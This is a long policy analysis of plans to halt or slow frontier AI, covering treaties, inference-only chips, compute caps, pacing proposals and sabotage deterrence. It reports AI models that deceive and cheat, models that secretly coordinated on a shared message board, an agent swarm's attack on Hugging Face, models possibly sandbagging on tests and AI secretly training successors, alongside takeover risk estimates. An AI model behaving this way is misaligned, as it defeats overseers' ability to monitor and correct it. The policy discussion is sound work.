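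The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted.

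Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track that many people, and a secret programme that recruited the best of them would be hard to hide. But a project to develop a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

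MIRI's staff admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They defend this ban partly by citing American nuclear law, under which some information about atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because when a magazine tried to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government dropped its case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates freedom of speech. Encryption is a discouraging example, since the United States controlled its export as a weapon until 1996 and then largely gave up.

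Plan A takes the opposite approach and has companies publish their frontier research, so that outsiders can judge the risks. Publication matters less during a halt, when no company should be training a frontier model. But secrecy would be a serious problem at the end of the halt, because outsiders who weren't allowed to read about the relevant methods could not easily judge whether researchers had solved alignment. Safety and capabilities research also overlap. A discovery about how models learn might help developers make them both safer and more capable, and officials would have to decide whether anyone could share it.

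AI systems that can do research themselves are a further difficulty, because interviewing scientists would reveal much less about what research was going on. In August 2025, MIRI's staff thought that people could keep using existing models without substantially advancing the development of superintelligence. A year later, Barnett named the race to automate AI research as one of the trends that could take away governments' ability to stop that development. The longer governments wait, the more likely they are to need to monitor the use of AI as well as its training.

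### Chips that can run models but not train them

Under the "hardwired" pause of October 2026, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only do inference, which means running a finished model to answer a question or do a task. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus.

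During inference, a chip passes the user's input through the model's weights without changing them. In training, it must also work backwards from each error, calculate how to adjust the weights and store the new values. Thousands of chips do this together and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs but runs existing models efficiently. Manufacturers could also design it to run only models that have passed a safety test.

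The most extreme design builds a particular model's weights into the circuits. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, describes an existing example, the HC1 from the Toronto company Taalas. It runs a small Meta model and, by the company's own figures, produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 chip. When the article appeared, nobody had published an independent test. The HC1 has some rewritable memory for adjusting the model, so the owner can still change the model's behaviour somewhat. Building in the weights doesn't remove every bottleneck, because the chip must still move the data that the model produces as it works (*Physical Foundation Models*, 2026).

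Such chips are a poor investment now because a new model soon replaces the one they contain. A long halt would remove that problem. Commercial pressure may also favour less specialised inference chips, whatever governments decide. Yuan and Long (2026) note in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that generating text takes little computation but a lot of memory, while ordinary AI chips have enormous computing power and too little memory. A chip designed to generate text could therefore be cheaper to use and presumably worse at training.

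Existing chips are harder to deal with. Governments would have to register the vast majority of them, check that nobody was using them for training, and retire them as the new chips became available. In the meantime, they could slow the connections between chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with cables about 4,000 times slower, which carry about 100 megabytes a second. Inference could continue because it sends much less data between racks.

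Fithian thinks cheating on the necessary scale would be very difficult. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A country that wanted to train a more advanced model would have to run a huge data centre for months while pretending to use it for something else.

This argument is strong in the first few years but weakens with time. At the same threefold yearly rate, a training run like Astra's would take only about two of today's chips after ten years. The gains would probably be smaller during a halt, since researchers would have less compute for experiments. Still, in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen make their promise of a decade or more conditional on the pace of such gains.

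Inference-only chips address the build-up of compute during an agreement. Plan A would reverse that build-up by destroying chips if the deal failed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the build-up also helps a country that starts cheating late reach the old frontier sooner. The MIRI draft lets factories keep making ordinary AI chips and relies on monitoring and a possible production cap. Under the hardwired pause, new chips would add very little to the world's training capacity.

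Governments could enforce the change at a few points in the supply chain. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines, depends on mirrors from one German firm. Each machine costs roughly $400 million, and *AI breakout time* says a sale of that size is much easier to trace than one of $40,000.

### Whether a halt would cause an economic crash

Fithian and his co-authors don't expect a halt to wreck the economy. They expect that companies would keep earning money from existing models, factories would still have chips to make, and businesses would have time to find uses for current AI. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown and other companies supported him, Nvidia's shares fell 3% in a day and Intel's fell 6%. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the L.A. Times that growth would not slow materially, because companies could still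 sell access to current models (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026).

One day's trading is weak evidence of how a ten-year halt would affect markets, though, and investors were reacting to a call for slower development, not to a ban. Barnett notes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Under a halt, some of that investment would lose much of its value even if sales of existing services did not fall. A halt could also protect the companies that already have the best models, since no newcomer could train a better one. The Berkeley academics expect these companies to become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them.

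### Limiting chips and leaving algorithms alone

In their article in Mint, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday do not call for a ban on research. They even suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could openly use training-capable chips for declared purposes. Their plan is therefore close to Plan A*, the Lightcone employee's proposal to restrict chips but not algorithms.

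A test with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives a rough idea of how much time a halt could gain. With Kokotajlo's assumptions, AI automates coding in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, this happens in 2039 instead, and getting from there to superintelligence takes well over five years rather than about sixteen months. The result depends heavily on the starting date, because a freeze blocks new chips but leaves existing ones running. It also assumes that the model is right about how much research depends on compute, which critics of this approach doubt.

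This approach avoids policing what scientists think and publish, so it would be much easier for a democracy to accept. However, the halt becomes less effective over time, and a single breakthrough could end it early. The approach seems reasonable for a delay of around ten years, but a halt of several decades would probably require governments to restrict research as well.

### What the time is for and how a halt would end

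The length of the halt depends on what people hope to do during it. Scher and colleagues want time for alignment research, and for governments to deal with unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but don't think anyone can rely on five years being enough.

Plan A relies on AI systems to do most of the alignment research, which MIRI's staff consider an irresponsible gamble. The first AI systems with roughly human ability may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. Either way, people would need good evidence that they could trust the systems or that they had gotten useful work out of them without trusting them. A halt avoids this problem but gives up the AI systems' extra help with the research.

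Some supporters of a halt want to make people more capable instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) prompted the draft treaty, favour using biotechnology to enhance human intelligence so that smarter researchers could work on alignment. If this meant selecting or editing embryos, the first of these researchers would need about twenty years to grow up. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody has shown how to do it at anywhere near the necessary scale. A halt for this purpose would have to last much longer than the ten-year hardwired pause.

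Plan A says that a halt may be as good as its own proposal, or better. Lifland is confident that Plan A is better than Plans B, C and D, but not that it is better than Plan S, the halt. Both Plan A and Plan S begin by stopping all training, so governments could stop first and decide later whether to resume, provided they hadn't already trained the model they feared.

The conditions for resuming training are the least developed part of the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to carry development forward. They leave the details open, and none of these conditions has an agreed test. The halt has no fixed end date, and the Executive Council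 needs consensus to change the rules. If the United States and China disagreed about the evidence, either could keep the restrictions in force indefinitely, and the other could resume training only by breaking or leaving the treaty.

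## Slowing development within one country first

A government can regulate the AI companies in its own territory without waiting for a rival country to agree. In practice this mostly means the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Between July and November 2026, employees of those developers, two of their chief executives and the AI Futures Project all called for some form of pacing. They meant quite different things by it, and few said how much slower development should be.

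### What employees and chief executives asked for

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In the passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They requested the means to slow down but not yet a slowdown, and did not specify how much to slow, what evidence would justify it or who would order it. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, also treats the letter as a call to prepare. He adds that many people grew far more alarmed in the following weeks, when they learned that OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to a shared message board, and had noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face.

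In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

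Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The essay's opening outline of the plan gives no figure for the limits. He concedes that some kinds of coordination among companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

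Antitrust law makes it difficult for companies to agree to slow down together. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, so companies might need a new exemption from Congress. This is a good argument for regulation, since companies can follow a government rule without making a deal with one another.

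In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined such a law on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it, when they began to use it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

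Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a company can use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt. If a company produced such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would leave its researchers working with the previous model half the time. The delay is meant to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement, and it gives people time to study each new model.

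Amodei prefers not to cap compute. Regulators would instead block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would give the government much more power than his September plan did, but he proposes no threshold values, leaving them to an agency.

Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version of these rules. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage of training, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects have continued and that the company is testing a 14-day waiting period. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. According to Diario TI, he calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments,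 and says self-regulation is not enough because one company that refuses could endanger everyone.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to the underlying assumption that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. He also argues that a company that races to the front to set a good example induces others to race too. Amodei partly accepts this criticism, writing that being ahead accelerates the field.

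On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Amodei mainly wants safety work to keep up with capability, but Altman and Brockman would limit even a perfectly aligned system, because people may be unable to control something they cannot begin to understand.

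They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text. They do not say where the limits should be, who would enforce them or whether they should become law. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. They say they want shared standards because OpenAI's September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether its rivals held themselves to anything comparable.

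### Four ways for a government to slow its companies

The AI Futures Project published a more detailed list of options for domestic regulation in August. The group wrote it in about a week and calls it tentative. They would start with the simplest options and move towards rules that work better but are harder to run.

| Rule | What companies would have to do | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
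|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving frontier models | Whether anyone is training | Only a stopgap |
| Compute shares | Spend at least 70% of compute on customers and 25% on published safety research | How each company divides its compute | Gains most of its time while AI is still less capable |
| Age limit | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | What the newer models are working on | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
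| Risk limit | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a set level | The company's safety cases and plans | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

Companies could cheat on the safety share by calling almost any research safety research. The AI Futures Project would make them publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used this compute to improve its models would be using its own resources to help all its competitors. But this rule may also lead companies to keep their best models and methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting the share at 5% and raising it to 25% once auditors have found a workable balance.

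The age limit is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. It would hardly slow progress if AI contributes little to AI research, but would slow it a lot if each model rapidly builds a better one. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming might accept the limit because they would expect it to have little effect. It would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals.

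Of these options, the group would most like the risk limit if a government could run it well. A company with a strong safety case could go faster, and would have a reason to choose a safer design even if it was ten times less efficient. To illustrate, the group supposes that AI developed at full speed would take eighteen months to go from automating all coding to surpassing top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of a takeover. Good regulation might lower this to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If there were three frontier companies, each could then be allowed a risk of about 1% a month.

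The monthly risk limit for each company assumes a period of eighteen months, over which the three companies would together run a risk of about 42%. Slowing development would lengthen that period. If it stretched to thirty months, each company's limit would have to fall to about 0.6% a month to keep the combined risk the same. Either limit is far higher than other industries accept. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and assessors have far better data on aircraft than on AI takeovers. A government could also use these risk judgements to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a compute rule that treated every company alike.

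People disagree about when to begin. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start roughly when AI can automate all coding, which its members expect to happen between 2027 and 2030. Time gained at that stage is more valuable because more capable systems can help with safety research. But a government that waits may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached one milestone when AI passes a more dangerous one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later.

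The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and to encourage companies to move resources to customers, new applications or safety only if they cross those thresholds. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but recommend preparing anyway. They see good evidence that AI is on its way to automating AI research, but less evidence of how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They also worry that governments would regulate badly.

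### Disclosing and reallocating compute

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project developed the compute rule into a fuller proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then move compute away from capabilities research. Both steps could be voluntary at first, and a later law could make them compulsory.

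Each company would first log all the work on its chips in a database, recording the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the hours. For some types of work, it would also record the model, the data, the transcript and whether the output fed into training. Since companies use different chips, they would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers would classify each job, and the company would publish the totals.

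Capabilities research includes anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It covers training, experiments with algorithms, and preparing data. The compute that a company's own AI agents use to help with this work also counts, so a cap would restrict automated researchers as well as training runs. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases are borderline, but they think the exact definition matters less than ensuring that nothing outside the capped category contributes much to capability.

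Their example shows what reallocation might do to one company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of every 100 chips, 45 are moved out of capabilities research. About 32 of them go to customers, and about 7 each go to the monitors and the other research. Every use except capabilities research and idle compute grows by the same factor, roughly 2.7, so safety research gains only in proportion to what it already had. The company still uses more chips for capabilities research than for safety. A government that cared mainly about safety research would need to set a separate minimum for it, like the one in the August list.

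The example's starting figures seem realistic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% went to serving customers. These are shares of spending, and the 66% includes safety work. The filing does not show how Anthropic divides compute between training, research and customers, which the disclosures would reveal.

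Disclosure would be useful even without a cap. Under a waiting period or a ban on some training method, a company could follow the rule on most of its chips and break it on a few unreported ones. An auditor with a full account of the company's compute would be more likely to notice. Disclosure would also let companies that slowed down voluntarily prove it.

### How a 15% cap could gain a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. This cap is stricter than the one in their worked example. A company that went from 64% to 15% would have a little under a quarter of its former compute for this research.

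The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the limits in the August proposals with its forecasting model, using Kokotajlo's or Lifland's median assumptions. It treated the limits as equivalent to leaving 10% for capabilities research. Companies could use 5% freely, and the group added another 5% to allow for safety discoveries that also improved capabilities.

A cruder calculation gives a figure close to a year for the November cap. A percentage cap on a growing supply of compute sets a company back by a fixed period. Bug.hr's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* puts the growth in the world's AI chip capacity at about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company that fell to 15% would regain its previous level of research compute in about fifteen months. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a 2.2-fold rate for OpenAI, at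 which recovery would take about twenty-two months.

Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. A 15% share of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have been about $1.3 billion. A year earlier, the company spent at least $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use. In dollars, the cap would therefore have returned this spending to about its level the year before.

Delaying the supply of compute by a year delays AI by a year only if compute is what limits progress. This assumption matters most, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimates the compute needed to develop each, and concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically. The study covers past discoveries in one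 stage of training, so it may be a poor guide to a period when AI agents do most of the research and need compute to run. Still, it suggests that the actual delay could be well under a year.

The estimate also depends on companies obeying the cap before AI systems take over most of the research. Larsen and Dean published it on 18 November, which left six weeks to build the logging system, agree on categories and find auditors. All the leading developers would have to take part, because any developer that didn't could reach the intelligence explosion on the old schedule. Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

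### Growth in total compute

Because the cap is a percentage of a company's total compute, research compute would fall sharply in January 2027 and then grow as fast as the total. The cap would therefore cause a single delay. Barnett found that the compute needed for the more demanding discoveries doubles each year. If companies' compute grows 2.2-fold or more a year, the cap will restrict those discoveries less every year.

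Developers plan to keep expanding their computing capacity quickly. Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, describes an OpenAI memo that planned for 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 1.9 in 2025. According to the memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and planned to have seven or eight by the end of 2027. Even without more efficient chips, Anthropic's plan would increase its computing capacity at least fivefold in about two years, more than enough to cancel the initial cut. Tangermann also cites reports that developers have delayed or cancelled about half of the data centres due to open in the United States, so the plans may prove optimistic.

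Reallocation could even speed up this growth. Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more than its compute could supply, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on serving them. Giving customers more compute would probably raise revenue, at least until competition lowered prices, and the company could spend that money on more chips. Companies would find the cap easier to accept as a result, but the slowdown would be harder to sustain as they added chips.

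A government could solve much of this by limiting the amount of research compute instead of the percentage, or by lowering the percentage each year. The August proposal recommends measuring the capabilities of companies' internal models and lowering the permitted percentage if progress is still too fast. That would also correct for a wrong guess about how much research depends on compute. Companies might then train their models to underperform on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

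### Research relabelled as customer service

A company that needs more research compute than the cap allows has an incentive to label research as something else, and serving customers is the largest category to hide it in. The simplest method is to train the next model on customers' conversations. Larsen and Dean count such conversations towards capabilities, even if the company paraphrases them first. In their example, this raises the total after reallocation from 19% to 20%.

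A less direct method would be harder to catch. A developer could sell cheap access to a friendly start-up that did AI research and shared the results. This would look like ordinary business in the logs unless someone examined what the customer was doing. An auditor could look for unusually large accounts, low prices and shared owners, but checking customers' work more closely would intrude on their privacy. The August post suggests that AI systems might help with audits, because an auditor can shut one down and wipe its memory after it has read confidential material.

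Cheating enough to matter would still be difficult. A company with a 15% cap that wanted its old research budget back would have to disguise about half its compute. Many employees would know, and the company would have to explain why so many supposed customers paid so little. Smaller deceptions are more likely, such as labelling an experiment that improves both safety and capability as safety research. Publishing the results is a better defence against this than trying to separate safety research from capability research, because competitors would gain from any useful result.

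### Whether slowing at home hands the lead to China

One of Fist and colleagues' criteria is that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. A rule that applies to all American developers is fair among them but puts the United States at a disadvantage to less cautious countries. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Diario TI, he would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

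The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow China too. It argues that much of China's progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. It estimates that American companies are 4 to 8 months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped. This implies that, without new American work to learn from, China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of the American pace.

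mtslive, in *America First*, makes a similar argument about openly available models from other countries. It relies on a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of how much various factors contribute to their progress, and its writer doesn't know how confident Leech is. Scher and colleagues' estimate of the time China would need to catch up, about six months, is half the AI Futures Project's. The claim that China would slow down somewhat seems sound, but nobody should build a schedule on the exact figure.

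The choice of rule also affects how much China can learn. Compute reallocation would give American companies more capacity to serve customers, which would give distillers more answers to copy, though from less capable models than they would otherwise have had. The age limit has a worse problem, because American companies would have to wait nine months to use a new model for AI research, while a Chinese developer that bought access or got it by disguising its identity could do so immediately. To prevent this, a government would need to restrict foreign access.

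The risk that China could steal American AI strengthens the case for slowing down. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterwards. Slower development and an urgent effort on security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Companies have security work to do, as Anthropic alone had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems by the end of November, according to Diario TI. But the argument holds only if companies improve their security faster than China closes the gap without theft.

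Hardware also constrains China. Fithian claims that the whole country has less of it than OpenAI, which suggests that Chinese developers could not take over at the American pace. If they came close, American companies could quickly return compute to research, since the chips would still be in their data centres. That reserve would be useful against China, but it would also make any intelligence explosion faster once the cap ended. Another risk is that companies that wanted to resume could exaggerate Chinese progress, and a government with poor intelligence about China might believe them.

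By Lifland's October estimates, slowing American companies alone would reduce the risk of a takeover by less than half as much as a verified deal with China would. The August example assumed better results from domestic regulation, but in both cases slowing domestically is much better than racing.

The AI Futures Project expects a domestic slowdown to gain at most about a year unless China also slows down. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up Plan A or an international halt.

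## Plans that do not slow development

The US government has not adopted any of these slowdowns. Its policy is to stay ahead of China and let AI companies police themselves. Other opponents of a slowdown would rely on the threat of sabotage between rival states, on making society harder to damage, or on using each generation of AI to make the next one safe.

### A national lead and voluntary commitments

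The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 presents AI as a race for "global dominance" that the United States must win. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure for AI, and international diplomacy and security. President Trump signed three accompanying executive orders. One promotes exports of complete American AI systems, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

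The plan includes safety research. The advocacy group ARI considers a call for major investment in interpretability, control and robustness to be the plan's central element, though it worries about limits on funding for states with "onerous" AI rules. A commentary in Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) objects that the plan does not address superintelligence.

A good argument for not slowing development is that only a country in the lead can spend some time on safety and set standards that others follow. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard faster than Congress can amend a law. Regulation has risks too, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

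In 2026 the administration began to examine AI models more closely. In May it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful systems. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. In June Trump signed an order that asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

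The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It is one page long and has four layers. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

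Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so each company can pick its own auditor. The four layers oblige companies to fix problems but set no level of risk at which a company must stop training or hold back a model. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord could still lead to something stronger. In Karnofsky's playbook, companies start with a rough voluntary standard that governments later turn into law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's text, in which the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's AI task force, wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". His group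 is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

But progress has been slow. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

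The plan works only if companies keep their commitments even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A large lead over China doesn't guarantee that, because several American companies share the lead, and any one that stopped to fix a problem would lose ground to the others. Lifland expects racing at nearly full speed to end worse than any of his other plans, though he also thinks it is the most likely to happen.

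### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is a plan built around the possibility that rival governments will not wait to find out how the United States would use its lead in AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

They reason that a state close to superintelligence threatens every other state. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have a strong motive to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that expects this has little reason to start. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

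*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter AI research that runs without people. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. The paper argues that a state that started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. It would accept a risk closer to three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The AI Futures Project's illustrative limit of 1% a month for each company is more than 3,000 times as high.

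Governments could respond to a dangerous project in steps:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, spying on employees' devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
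| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI |

The threat is credible because attack is much cheaper than defence. A state could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them would then take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Deterrence requires a shared understanding of the situation but not long treaty negotiations. Ordinary AI development could continue while bids for dominance stalled, so the plan might delay superintelligence without anyone agreeing to a slowdown.

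The same reasoning counts against some rival plans. If the United States gathered its chips and best researchers in a desert compound to build superintelligence, China could see the site by satellite, and many of the researchers would be Chinese citizens. A voluntary moratorium would fail for a different reason, since armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. MIRI's draft treaty largely avoids this second criticism because it includes inspections and the threat of force.

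Terrorists are harder to deter than governments, so the plan also includes nonproliferation. States would keep track of advanced chips, companies would protect their model weights, and models would refuse dangerous requests. The remaining part is competitiveness. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make its own AI chips so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off the supply. They also want it to adopt AI in its armed forces, write legal rules for AI agents and limit the political disruption from automation.

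### Detecting a bid and containing the response

Sabotage can deter only what a rival can detect in time. A satellite can show a large data centre but not whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. There is also no clear moment when AI stops assisting researchers and starts replacing them. Even developers can miss what their own systems are doing, as OpenAI did with its models' shared message board. A foreign intelligence service would have had to notice the board before the company did.

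Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage would reveal a lot, because an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That is plausible for a company but less so for a secret government project. They also say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, but they call this idea speculative.

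Under the plan, developers would protect their weights from terrorists and criminals, but rival intelligence services would still need to be able to get in. Both are possible for a while, since a system that keeps out criminals may not keep out a major power. But many people who work on AI risk also want protection against the most capable states, and achieving it would make sabotage much harder.

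The other major worry is escalation. In the Cold War, retaliation would have followed an unmistakable nuclear attack. Here a government would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, and the target might treat the strike as the start of a war. Covert sabotage is less provocative, partly because training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may blame a bug. But then it has not been deterred, and if it does suspect sabotage, it may blame the wrong country.

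To reduce these risks, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and develop cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles. These measures would help, but none makes the effects of sabotage permanent. An attack on a data centre leaves copied weights and published algorithms intact, so the attacker may have to strike again.

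Their best reply is that governments may sabotage a project that frightens them whether or not anyone recommends it. The United States, for example, seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. If the danger of sabotage exists anyway, it makes sense to reduce the chance that it leads to war. But this makes deterrence more of a stopgap than a full plan. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and think states that want more capable AI will have reason to accept verification. By then, those states would need much of the inspection system that Plan A requires.

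### Resilience and defensive technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone is about to gain such a decisive advantage. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. It distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Invention can be very fast while changes in how people work remain slow.

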